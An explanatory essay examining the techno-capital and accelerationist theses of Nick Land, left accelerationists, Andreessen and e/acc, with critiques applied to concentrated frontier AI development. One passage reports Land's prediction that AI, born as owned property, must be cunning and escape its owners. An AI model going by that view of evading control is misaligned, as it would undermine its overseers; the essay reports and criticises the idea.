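# Techno-capital acceleration and the concentration of frontier AI development

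## What the techno-capital thesis claims

The techno-capital thesis is that technology and capital drive each other's growth in a self-sustaining acceleration that nobody controls and that people should welcome. The British philosopher Nick Land gave the thesis its best-known form, and investors and engineers in Silicon Valley took up a more cheerful version in the 2020s. Writers who use the term "techno-capital" treat technology and capital as a single process in which better machines earn profits that pay for still better machines.

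The techno-capital thesis combines four claims. The feedback claim is that better technology attracts capital and that more capital produces better technology. The self-sustaining claim is that this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without a push from outside. The autonomy claim is that no person, firm or state can steer or stop the loop. The endorsement claim is that people ought to help it along. Rising investment in AI might support the feedback claim, but it would not settle the other three. No growth figure could establish the endorsement claim, because it is a value judgement.

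### Feedback and loop gain

In negative feedback, the output of a process pushes the process back towards a set state. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off once the room is warm enough, so the temperature varies only a little around 20.

In positive feedback, the output of a process strengthens the process itself. For example, a microphone near the loudspeaker it feeds picks up faint noise, which the amplifier makes louder and the loudspeaker plays back into the microphone. After a few rounds, the noise becomes a howl. "Positive" means that the feedback acts in the same direction as the original change, not that the result is good. Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* uses the thermostat as an example of a stabilising circuit and describes commerce and industry as a circuit of the opposite kind, in which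 each excites the other.

When a singer uses a microphone in a room with loudspeakers, some of the amplified sound always returns to the microphone. This positive feedback becomes a howl only if enough of the sound returns. Loop gain is the size of a change after one trip around a feedback loop, divided by its original size.

With a gain of 0.5, a single push of 1 returns 0.5 in the first round, then 0.25, then 0.125. The total, including the original push, approaches 2, so the loop doubles the push's effect. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 at a gain of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a gain of 1.1, the same push returns 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.331. The fiftieth return is about 117, and the total grows without limit. The dividing line is a gain of exactly 1, where every round returns 1 and the total grows by the same amount each time.

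Investment can feed back in the same way as sound. If somebody invests an extra $1 billion in AI, the better technology it buys might lead people to invest a further $500 million that they would otherwise have put elsewhere. If each later round also brings in half as much as the one before, total investment comes to $2 billion, including the original billion, and the loop then needs a new push from outside. That economy fits the feedback claim but not the self-sustaining claim, which requires each extra dollar to bring back more than a dollar. The speed of growth also depends on how long a round takes. At a gain of 1.1, the returning investment doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about seven years if a round takes a year and about seven months if it takes a month.

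The howl also shows that a self-sustaining loop can be controlled. It continues without further noise from the singer, but anyone who can reach the volume knob can end it by turning the amplifier down until the gain falls below 1. Even if nobody does, the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its limit. An economic loop with a gain above 1 today might likewise have a control that somebody can reach, or a limit that nobody chose. Someone can accept the self-sustaining claim and still reject the endorsement claim, much as a listener can understand all this about the howl and still hate the noise.

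### The vocabulary of the AI industry

Capital, in the ordinary sense, is wealth used to produce more wealth: the money people invest, and the buildings and machines it buys. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, as opposed to running costs such as wages and electricity. In AI, most capital expenditure goes on data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers, and on the specialised chips inside them. These supply compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds, until it performs well. Each customer request to the finished model also uses compute.

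A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some laboratories rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so the firm that pays for the data centre may not be the one that trains the model. Laboratories commonly keep the parameters, or weights, of their best models private and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. These models matter to concentration because a firm that could not afford to train one can still use it.

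Reports on the industry's income often use run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $5 billion over the past twelve months.

The strongest models now come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI build competing models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release many of the leading open-weight models.

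In the loop that the techno-capital thesis describes, investors' money pays for data centres, the compute in them trains better models, the models bring in revenue, and the revenue attracts more investment. Hope of future revenue can also attract investment, but that investment does not show that the loop sustains itself, because the revenue has not yet arrived.

Land uses "capital" much more widely, to mean anything that consistently feeds the acceleration of society. Under that definition, the feedback claim is true whatever happens in any actual economy. The claim is worth testing under the ordinary definition because it could turn out to be false.

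### The senses of "accelerationism"

Accelerationism is the family of views that the process driving capitalism and technology should or will be intensified rather than restrained. Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, introduced the word as a criticism in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and others later adopted it with pride, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Noys had in mind a few French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. Alex Williams, in a 2013 essay for the art journal e-flux, quotes Noys's summary of the attitude as "the worse the better".

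Three later uses matter here, and they differ mainly in which of the four claims their users accept.

Land accepts all of these claims. In his account, commerce and industry drive each other in a runaway circuit, mankind is "its temporary host, not its master", and the only way forward is to go further into the process. The last two points are in some tension, since a process that nobody can influence does not need supporters.

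The left's use comes from Williams and Nick Srnicek, whose *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* appeared in Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They grant that competition between firms has driven technology forward, which is most of the feedback claim. But they think capitalism has begun to hold technology back, citing patent wars and an endless supply of slightly better consumer gadgets. If so, the feedback loop does not sustain its own acceleration. They also reject the autonomy claim, because they want planning and "collective self-mastery" to turn the existing infrastructure to common ends. They want faster technology but expect it only from a post-capitalist society. They argue that Land confuses speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism may move fast, but always within the same narrow limits, whereas acceleration includes the power to choose a direction. Land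 replies that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial".

Silicon Valley's use is the most recent. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that favours AI progress as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a May 2022 tweet from an account named Beff Jezos, and Hsu, in *beff jezos and effective accelerationism*, identifies the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur. The movement's early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, qualifies the autonomy claim. It holds that accurate control of so complex a process is "practically impossible" but that over-regulation can slow it down, which leaves supporters a role. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, describes an upward spiral that never ends and wants people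 to propel it deliberately, but he drops the autonomy claim and holds that people are, and always will be, the masters of technology.

People who would not call themselves accelerationists divide the claims in other ways. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, an essay on the economics blog *Noahpinion*, separates the belief that progress will continue from the belief that progress is good, since a person may hold one without the other. The essay accepts both with reservations. It argues that there are still discoveries to make but that they have probably become more expensive to find, and it doubts that progress will sustain itself. The blogger Scott Alexander holds almost the reverse combination. He expects unchecked competition to continue until it has destroyed everything humans value, regards that as a catastrophe, and concludes that humans, or something that respects them, must take control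 of it.

Violent far-right groups also use the word "accelerationism", for attempts to hasten the collapse of society through terrorism, and that is a different subject.

### Why concentration matters to the thesis

A process that nobody controls is easiest to picture as a market of many thousands of firms. If one owner refuses to invest, customers move to a rival and total investment hardly changes. Frontier AI looks different because a handful of companies make the largest decisions, such as whether to build another data centre or begin another training run, and the people who make those decisions can be identified. A government can regulate five companies more easily than five thousand, and five can more easily reach an agreement, so somebody may be able to control the pace of development.

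It is less clear whether these few decision-makers can slow development. Each company may fear that a competitor will take its place if it slows down alone, so all of them may press on even if every one would prefer to slow down. The autonomy claim would then be true of each company individually, but it might still be false of the companies together or of a state with authority over them. The small number of decision-makers therefore weakens the autonomy claim but does not refute it.

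Concentration also matters to the claim that the loop is self-sustaining. When a few firms do most of the spending, the loop's gain depends on a few budgets, and it could fall below 1 if two or three boards lose confidence in the same year. This risk is smaller with thousands of small investors, because their changes of mind tend to cancel out.

Concentration is a particular problem for the endorsement claim because its defenders in Silicon Valley rely so heavily on competition. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. It infers that a civilisation adapts fastest when many different firms and methods compete, and that central control is dangerous partly because corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below. An industry in which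 a few companies train similar models with similar methods has less of the variance that this argument requires. Andreessen also relies on competition, and believes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. Five rivals are not a monopoly and may compete fiercely, but if the loop rewards whoever can spend most, the growth he wants to speed up works against the competition he trusts to restrain it.

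## Nick Land's account of capital as a self-amplifying process

Nick Land began writing about capital in the late 1980s, at first opposing it, while he taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, the philosopher Tuomas (2022) points to a 1988 essay in which Land encouraged a feminist uprising against capital. By the early 1990s Land had changed sides. He spent part of the decade in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a Warwick group that mixed philosophy with science fiction. According to *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, Sadie Plant founded the group and Land led it after she left academia. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of the far right. Tuomas sees no fundamental break between the early and the late Land, because from the early 1990s onwards Land kept to the idea that capital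 grows through positive feedback that escapes human control.

### From Marx to Deleuze and Guattari

In an 1848 speech, Karl Marx said he would vote for free trade, though he did not expect it to help workers. He thought that tariffs preserved the existing order, while free trade hastened the revolution by breaking up old nationalities and setting workers and owners more sharply against each other. Land quotes the passage in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (reposted on the blog Obsolete Capitalism). Marx wanted to speed capitalism up in order to end it. Land also favors speeding it up, but he sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it, since capitalism constantly destroys its own earlier forms.

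Another source is the passage on machines in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. A carpenter guides a plane by skill, but in the automatic factory Marx describes, the skill has passed into the machinery and the worker only tends it. In *#ACCELERATE#*, an anthology of accelerationist writing, Mackay and Avanessian summarise this as a reversal in which the machine animates the worker. Marx still expected capital to obstruct the productive powers it had created, until another form of society replaced it. The French writer Jacques Camatte disagreed. On Mackay and Avanessian's account, he thought capital had already become independent of human will and its contradictions would not bring it down. He regarded this as a disaster and urged people to "leave this world".

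The slogan "accelerate the process" comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who credit it to Nietzsche. They proposed going further into the market, in answer to the economist Samir Amin, who had advised poor countries to withdraw from it. They hoped for more deterritorialization, the loosening of people or things from the place, custom or role that held them. For example, village custom may keep a field in one family and tie labourers to it. If the law then lets the family sell, the field goes to the highest bidder, and the labourers can look for wages in town.

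Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism also does the reverse, which they called reterritorialization. In town, the labourers find company housing, passports and national loyalties. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book about Land, reminds him that for Deleuze and Guattari states, nations and families always return. Land replies that the two thinkers have "absolutely zero authority" for him and that he does not care about their reservations.

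Land equates deterritorialization with positive feedback, but the word itself means only that something is loosened from its place. That can happen just once, whereas positive feedback requires each change to cause more of the same. A family that sells its field might put the money into a cotton mill, which attracts more labourers and leads other families to sell. It might equally spend the money on a large house, and the process would stop. Land needs a reason to think that the first outcome is typical.

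### Land's argument in five steps

Land never sets out his argument as a proof. *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994) mix philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, so readers have to reconstruct his argument with the help of his later, calmer texts.

1. Commerce and industry excite each other. Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that people can produce more by taking a roundabout route. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week and far more afterwards. He saves and improves his technology in a single act. In *Teleoplexy*, a 2014 chapter from the publisher Urbanomic, Land concludes that technology and economics are barely distinct, and he calls the combined process "techonomic".

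2. The circuit closes and grows more automatic. Firms count human work as a wage cost and use machines as a substitute for it. Land, in *Meltdown*, adds that the owners are not in charge either, because they benefit only as long as they maximise profit.

3. Means become ends. Competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better equipment, because those that do not will fall behind. People first made equipment in order to satisfy other wants, but improving it becomes the aim of the whole system. Lê gives this step its clearest statement, and Land agrees with most of it.

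4. Capital comes to behave as an intelligence. Firms try many investments, keep the ones that work and use the proceeds to try more, so the system as a whole gets better at solving problems. Land calls this "teleoplexy", which he defines as self-reinforcing "cybernetic intensification" in a passage quoted by the Diffractions Collective.

5. Politics appears only as a brake. In *Machinic Desire*, Land divides processes into "cyberpositive" and "cybernegative" ones, his terms for positive and negative feedback, as an essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) explains. He counts human resistance as cybernegative and calls it the Human Security System.

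If these steps held, they would support the feedback, self-sustaining and autonomy claims, though not the endorsement claim.

### What Land means by calling capitalism artificial intelligence

In a 2017 video interview that Tuomas cites, Land said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. In his view, the market already does what an artificial intelligence would do. It collects information, tests solutions, drops the failures and uses the gains to improve its own equipment. *On Nick Land* (Wark, 2017) quotes an early passage in which Land calls AI "an invader" and denies that it is an object for academics to study. On this account, researchers who think they are inventing AI are adding the next part to capitalism, an older system.

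On a weaker reading, the market processes information but is not a mind. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Land admires, argued that prices bring together knowledge that no single person has. When frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Leeds who has heard nothing about the frost buys less. The market has processed information, but a thermostat does that too, and few people would call it intelligent. Lê notes that Ludwig von Mises, another economist of Hayek's school, rejected the idea that the market is an autonomous machine and traced everything it does to the decisions of individual people. A commenter on Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* asked why anyone should use the word "intelligence" here, since evolution also finds good solutions by trial and error.

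It is hard to think of an observation that would favour the stronger reading, that capital as a whole is intelligent. If a government taxed an industry and the industry moved abroad within a year, Land could say that capital had defended itself, but Mises could say that several hundred owners had each seen a chance to pay less tax. An economy that kept growing although everybody in it wanted to stop would look like better evidence for Land. Mises could explain that too, because any firm that stopped alone would lose its customers to its rivals. Land asserts that the whole system is intelligent without showing what this explains. His claim that capital is autonomous does not depend on it, because a system can be impossible to steer without having a mind, as a traffic jam is.

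Land made one good prediction about computer science. In *Meltdown* he expected the breakthroughs to come from connectionism, which trains networks of simple connected units, rather than from expert systems, which follow rules that people have written. He also thought that nobody would be able to predict how connectionist systems behaved. Today's frontier laboratories train neural networks, which are connectionist systems. This reflects well on his judgement about AI, but someone could have made the same prediction without any theory of capital.

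### How well the steps hold

Land gives reasons for his claim that commerce and industry excite each other, and industrial history has many examples. But the fisherman's net shows only that investment can yield a return. A second net will probably help less than the first, and a tenth may not help at all. If returns keep shrinking, the loop gain eventually falls below 1 and growth fades. Böhm-Bawerk's point therefore supports the feedback claim but doesn't settle whether the feedback sustains itself.

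There is also evidence that the circuit grows more automatic, since machines have replaced a great deal of human work. But in the 2017 essay Land writes "autonomy, or automation" as if the two were the same. An automatic lift works without an attendant, but it still goes to the floor the passenger chooses. To get from automation to autonomy, Land needs his other point, that owners are forced to maximise profit. This is true where a rival would take the business of any owner who relented, but not where an owner has no close rivals or where owners can reach an agreement.

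Tuomas adds that capital still cannot circulate without human labour, so workers can resist it by striking. Land could reply that every round of automation leaves fewer workers whose strike would matter. That prediction will prove wrong if new kinds of work appear as fast as machines take over the old ones.

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that competition favours growth for its own sake. Suppose two owners each start with 100 machines, which earn 10 per cent a year. One spends all the profit, and the other uses it to buy more machines. After ten years the first still has 100 machines, and the second has 259. If this continues, people who reinvest will own nearly all the machines. This does not show that growth is anybody's final aim, since the second owner may be saving for her children.

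Real owners may not reinvest enough, either. Land complains to Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and then spend the eggs on other projects. In effect, he concedes that a society can hold the loop gain below 1 by spending the returns. If an investment of $1 brings in $1.20, but people take out half of that for consumption and taxes, only 60 cents is reinvested.

Land's case against politics rests largely on the claim, made in the 2017 essay, that acceleration shortens the time people have to think and decide, until any response would take too long. Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law. A process that doubles every ten years will grow by about 15 per cent in that time, and the law will probably still fit the problem, but a process that doubles every six months will grow sixteenfold. This is the best argument Land offers for the autonomy claim,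 and researchers could test it by comparing the speed of an industry with the speed of its regulators. Its weakness is that people can prepare a response in advance. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading after a very steep fall in prices, although no committee could meet in time to order it.

The claim that politics is *only* a brake is harder to defend, because governments also pay for research, build roads and power grids, and enforce the contracts investors rely on. Land comes close to admitting this when he tells Lê that nobody can understand capitalism as a historical reality without understanding how it defends itself politically.

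In *Meltdown*, Land lists ten dates as thresholds of acceleration: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap between them is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to 1. If the halving continued forever, the gaps would total 512 years, and infinitely many thresholds would fall before 2012. The *Editors' Introduction* to Land's collected writings (Urbanomic, 2011) describes a worldwide circuit that "reaches infinite density".

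This forecast requires much more than a self-sustaining loop. With a gain of 1.1 and rounds of fixed length, investment grows without limit but remains finite on any given date. For investment to become infinite by a certain date, the loop must also keep speeding up, and Land does not explain what would make each round so much shorter than the last. The date passed without the event, and Tuomas concludes that Land was plainly wrong. If the list is fiction, as a defender might argue and as the style of *Meltdown* suggests, it cannot count as evidence for the thesis.

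### Whether the thesis is true by definition

In the 2017 essay, Land defines capital broadly, as anything that consistently feeds social acceleration, and uses this definition to argue against the left accelerationists. If a planned economy accelerated technology faster than markets do, its planning office would count as capital under his definition.

In his first book, *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land writes that there has never been capitalism as "an achieved system", because politics has always restrained competition. The blogger roselyddon quotes this remark in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*. With the remark and the definition together, Land can credit every acceleration to capital and blame every slowdown on restraint, so no record of economic growth could count against his thesis.

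Land's definition guarantees that whatever accelerates a society is capital, but not that any society has enough capital to keep accelerating, or that nobody could take it away. The claims that capital is self-sustaining and autonomous are therefore claims about the world, which the definition alone can't establish.

To test those two claims, Land would need a measure of acceleration independent of his theory, such as growth in output per worker or the falling price of computation. He seems to recognise this. The Diffractions Collective reports that he praised a writer who asked why accelerationists were discussing community projects "instead of measuring teleoplexy". But he gives no such measure in the texts his argument rests on.

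### Hyperstition

Land and the Ccru used the word "hyperstition", a blend of "hyper" and "superstition", for an idea that helps to make itself true. The Wikipedia article *Nick Land* quotes his description of it as an experimental science of "self-fulfilling prophecies". In a bank run, for example, enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail that their withdrawals make it fail. The techno-capital thesis could work similarly. Investors who believe that AI will transform the economy pay for data centres, which make the transformation more likely.

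A belief can make itself true only if people act on it and their actions can bring about what they believe. Investors who believe in AI can pay for a data centre, but they cannot ensure that customers will want what it produces.

Hyperstition also fits badly with the autonomy claim. Under hyperstition, Land's supporters strengthen the loop by spreading the idea. If belief strengthens the loop, disbelief should weaken it, so Land's critics also have some influence over the process.

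### Exit, fragmentation and competing jurisdictions

Land expects capital to do best where political power is divided. He tells Lê that capitalism began in the city states of northern Italy because they could not agree on what they wanted. A military engineer could take an invention from one city to the next, and a city that turned it down might then face a neighbour that had accepted it. Land describes capitalism as "basically the exploitation of the coordination problem", meaning that it advances when rivals cannot act together to restrain it.

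Land thinks China shows the opposite. In his telling, the Chinese were extremely good at preventing capitalism until a century of foreign humiliation destroyed their ability to do so. Capitalism escaped again under Deng Xiaoping, and Land suspects that China's present leaders are looking for ways to bring it back under control. He expects they would succeed if China dominated the world and no longer had to worry about competitors.

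These remarks make the autonomy claim much weaker than it looks in *Meltdown*. If China contained capitalism for centuries, then people can stop the loop under some conditions. Land has reason to claim only that rival powers cannot stop it while they remain rivals.

This is why Land cares about how capital could protect itself from states. He borrows an answer from the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who used to write as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin calls ordinary property "secondary" because it exists only with the permission of a government that could tax it or take it away. "Sovereign" property needs no permission because its owner can defend it. Yarvin proposes a patchwork of many states, each run as a corporation with tradable shares. Residents who dislike the management cannot vote it out, but they can leave for a competitor, and the threat of exit is supposed to deter the management from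 governing badly. Land finds Yarvin's question more valuable than his answer, but still regards a full system of sovereign property as a way to free capitalism from outside control.

Fragmentation matters for an industry with only a few leading firms. In *Crypto-Current*, his 2018 work on Bitcoin, Land writes that "Capital is essentially capitals, at war" (quoted in 421's *Nick Land*). Three laboratories in a bitter race would fit that description, but a single laboratory without rivals, or three that had agreed on a common pace, would not. By Land's reasoning, an industry without such rivalry would resemble the China he describes more than northern Italy. Marx thought that competition tends to gather capital into fewer hands. If he was right, the competition Land relies on could eventually leave a single winner. In Yarvin's terms, even the richest laboratory owns only secondary property,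 because its data centres stand on the territory of a state that can regulate or seize them.

Land says little about the AI laboratories in his conversation with Lê, and he names no AI company. He mentions large language models once, just before he admits that he and other neoreactionaries may have exaggerated the danger of politics destroying capitalism. Lê suggests that politics resembles a project to make AI friendly, with capitalism as the AI, and Land replies that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous". Other writers have been more willing to apply his work to the industry. A critic in the art magazine Spike quotes *Meltdown* as an accurate description of how companies now finance AI.

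One remark in *Meltdown* applies to a company with a private model. Land predicts that AI will first appear as somebody's property, with police already waiting for it, and will therefore have to be cunning from the start. He treats ownership as a constraint the AI will try to escape, and does not consider that the owner, rather than the AI, might gain power.

### Objections and replies

Tuomas's main objection is ecological. He thinks the acceleration of capital is more likely to end in a climate catastrophe than in a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. His example is Bitcoin, which uses an enormous amount of electricity. Land admires it because it works without banks or government supervision. If Tuomas is right, the positive feedback produces damage that eventually stops it. He found only a few passing mentions of the subject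 in Land's works.

A follower of Land could reply that scarcity raises prices, which sends investors in search of substitutes. Expensive coal, for example, makes solar panels and nuclear reactors more attractive. This is a good reply for anything that has a price, but a factory owner usually pays nothing for the harm done by carbon dioxide unless a government imposes a charge. Here the market would depend on politics, which Land treats as a brake.

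A grimmer reply is that capital might not need a planet fit for people, which is suggested by Land's description in *Meltdown* of the "dissolution of the biosphere into the technosphere". Capital would then survive only if machines learned to maintain themselves before the environmental damage reached the people who maintain them now, and Land gives no reason to expect that they would.

Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, objects to its politics. In a passage that e-flux quotes, he says accelerationists reason that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals ought to make capitalism more extreme. According to Tuomas, Noys called Land's version "Deleuzian Thatcherism" in *Malign Velocities* (2014). Land had written that the machinic revolution must move away from socialist regulation and towards freer markets, which Tuomas considers almost the same as the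 programme of the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher. Tuomas also points out that Land's ideas matured just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when capitalism seemed to be beyond the reach of politics. Land may have taken an impression from that decade to be a general truth about history.

Land could answer that Thatcher's Britain was far from what he has in mind, since he tells Lê that the world has seen nothing like a libertarian society. He could add that "the worse the better" suits people who hope for something better after capitalism, as Marx did in 1848, whereas he has never promised humans that. *Meltdown* predicts that nothing human will survive the near future. This answer frees Land from the charge of false hope, but it gives human readers no obvious reason to support him.

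The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani was at first close to Land's ideas but later turned against them. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he accepts that processes such as capitalism can accelerate but denies that their success justifies them. Land treats the market as a test of what deserves to survive. Negarestani replies that a price is only a signal of who had power and what was scarce at the time, and cannot show that the outcome was right.

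He also distinguishes what a process has selected from what it was selecting *for*. Many successful AI companies have offices in San Francisco, for example, but that doesn't show that investors chose them for their location. Showing that a shared trait made the winners succeed requires a further argument.

Land argues that if everything people want leads through Pythia, his name for a powerful AI, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani objects that needing something as a means does not make it the end. He needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing. Land's belief that every intelligence ends up pursuing its own improvement leads him to reject the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

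Negarestani reports that Lê, defending Land in 2019, argued that human reasons may be little more than prejudices and that superior intelligences may sort good ideas from bad ones better than any debate could, so only time will tell who was right. Negarestani points out that this is itself a reason for doing without reasons. He adds that people design the conditions of selection. Patent and competition law, for instance, help determine which firms survive, and people can argue about those laws and change them.

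Land could avoid much of this criticism by giving up the endorsement claim. Lê says that asking whether Land is for or against acceleration misses the point, and Land agrees. But in the same conversation, Land still judges outcomes by whether they are good for capital. He says that Chinese dominance would not be a good outcome "from the point of view of capital escapology", meaning capital's prospects of escaping human control. He gives people no reason to judge outcomes that way.

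## How other accelerationists changed the thesis

Later accelerationists give people reasons to want the acceleration, but to do so they have to change Land's account of who controls the process or what it does to people.

### Left accelerationism

In their 2013 manifesto in Critical Legal Thinking, Srnicek and Williams describe capitalism's infrastructure as a springboard to a post-capitalist society and see no need to destroy it. A supermarket chain, for example, has software that predicts how much bread each town will buy. A public agency might adapt that software to send food where people need it, whether or not they can pay.

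Srnicek and Williams keep the idea of positive feedback but treat politics as part of the loop, whereas Land thinks politics slows it down. They argue that technology and society change each other, so new institutions, media and political organisations could strengthen one another and the technology they use. They want technology to develop faster because they think the left needs it to win political conflicts, but they do not believe technology will end those conflicts by itself.

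Their proposal depends on economic planning. They admire Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to manage an economy with computer models, and similar Soviet experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. They admit that both failed, which they blame on the political and technological limits of the time. Faster computers have removed some of the technological limits. The political ones may be harder to remove, since the manifesto calls for a legitimate central authority alongside looser networks but names no organisation that could provide it.

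Land's reply, that nobody can separate technology from capitalism, depends partly on how he defines capital, but it also includes a testable claim that technology advances quickly only where rivals compete. The space programmes of the mid-twentieth century, whose promise Srnicek and Williams want to fulfil, provide evidence for both sides. Governments funded and directed them without expecting a profit, so fast technological progress does not always need a market. But the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and the progress did not sustain itself, since it slowed when they cut spending.

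Srnicek and Williams's complaint about slightly better gadgets is much weaker now that private companies have built AI systems that few people would describe that way. Srnicek and Williams could still object to what companies build these systems for.

Srnicek later wrote about the companies that own digital infrastructure. In *Platform Capitalism*, he argued that a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, which pushes these markets towards monopoly, and he suggested publicly owned platforms. If the same reasoning holds for AI, concentration could help the left accelerationists, because a government would have only a few companies' data centres to take over. The takeover would also give the government great power over everyone who relied on those data centres.

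### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In an October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. His account of the machine is mostly about prices. When the price of something is high, entrepreneurs see that they can make money by supplying it more cheaply. They find technology that produces more with less labour and material, competitors copy them, and the price falls. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and this new demand creates opportunities for other entrepreneurs, so the process starts again.

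Andreessen thinks technology can keep cutting prices and freeing money for new spending forever, because human wants are endless and good ideas combine to produce better ones. Suppose new technology cuts a family's monthly telephone bill from $60 to $20, and the family spends the $40 it saves on guitar lessons. Guitar teachers become busier and raise their prices, so somebody writes a program that teaches the guitar for $10 a month. The family now has $30 to spend on something else.

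Much of economic history looks like this, which supports the feedback claim. But endless wants do not guarantee endless demand, although Andreessen infers the second from the first. A guitarist who loses her job may want lessons as much as before but be unable to pay for them. Andreessen answers that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do.

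Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour spent typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. The secretary benefits because the surgeon's hours are limited. If a company could cheaply make as many typing machines as it liked, he might have to accept a wage no higher than the cost of running one. Comparative advantage means he could still find work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on.

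The story also does not show that AI investment sustains itself. When the family's telephone bill falls by $40, the telephone company loses $40 of revenue. If an AI company halves its prices, its revenue rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. Otherwise customers spend the savings elsewhere, such as on guitar lessons, and that money does not pay for the next data centre. Andreessen's spiral could continue across the whole economy while the loop in the AI industry weakened.

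If the spiral sustained itself whatever people did, it would not need the deliberate push that Andreessen asks for. His position makes more sense if he means that the spiral continues unless governments obstruct it, which is the danger that worries him most. This reading requires him to reject the autonomy claim, and he does.

Andreessen differs most from Land over what becomes of humans. Land expects capital to use people for a while and then go on without them. Andreessen says the techno-capital machine "works for us". As evidence, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value it creates, while the rest goes to everyone else. He also imagines a population of 50 billion on Earth before people settle other planets.

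Nordhaus's figure is good evidence that people have benefited from technology, but it doesn't show that they control it or will go on benefiting. On Land's view, people have received so much because capital needed them as workers and customers. Andreessen borrows the name of Land's machine but does not answer Land's argument that the machine's need for people is temporary.

### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

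Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as bayeslord released *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. The text begins with physics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in petrol. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself to absorb the energy and release it as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation.

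The rest of the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* builds on England's idea. Living things capture free energy, and many copies capture it faster than one, so physics favours replication and therefore evolution. Intelligence helps living things find resources more quickly than evolution could. Intelligent beings form companies and states, which compete for resources, and markets give more to those that are useful to the whole civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, as Land had said, and a growing civilisation will capture ever more energy. Since most free energy lies outside the solar system, the civilisation should eventually spread to the stars. Verdon and bayeslord call this tendency the "will of the universe" and conclude that people should help it along.

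Verdon and bayeslord cite a family of results that relate heat to probability. If a system follows a certain path and releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, that path is *e*^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its exact reverse, where *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. When *Q* is ten times *kT*, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why hot tea cools in a cold room and doesn't heat itself back up.

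But the formula compares a path only with its own reverse, whereas Verdon and bayeslord need to compare different futures, such as one in which civilisation grows and one in which it stays the same size. A future that releases a lot of heat may be hard to undo but also hard to reach. Coal, for example, releases heat when it burns, but it can lie underground for millions of years because nothing sets it alight. Accelerationists care about how fast change happens, which no one can predict from thermodynamics alone.

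A preference for releasing heat is also not a preference for intelligence. The sun releases far more energy every second than all life on Earth, and it has no intelligence. A nuclear war would also release a lot of heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the core of e/acc as the belief that a simple physical principle favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. England's hypothesis could help explain how life began and still not support such a general claim.

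In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader objected that knowing where the universe is heading does not tell people whether they should help it get there. He imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he believes the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but he still ought to treat her. If growth is certain, people don't need to help it along, and if it is uncertain, they need some other reason to prefer it.

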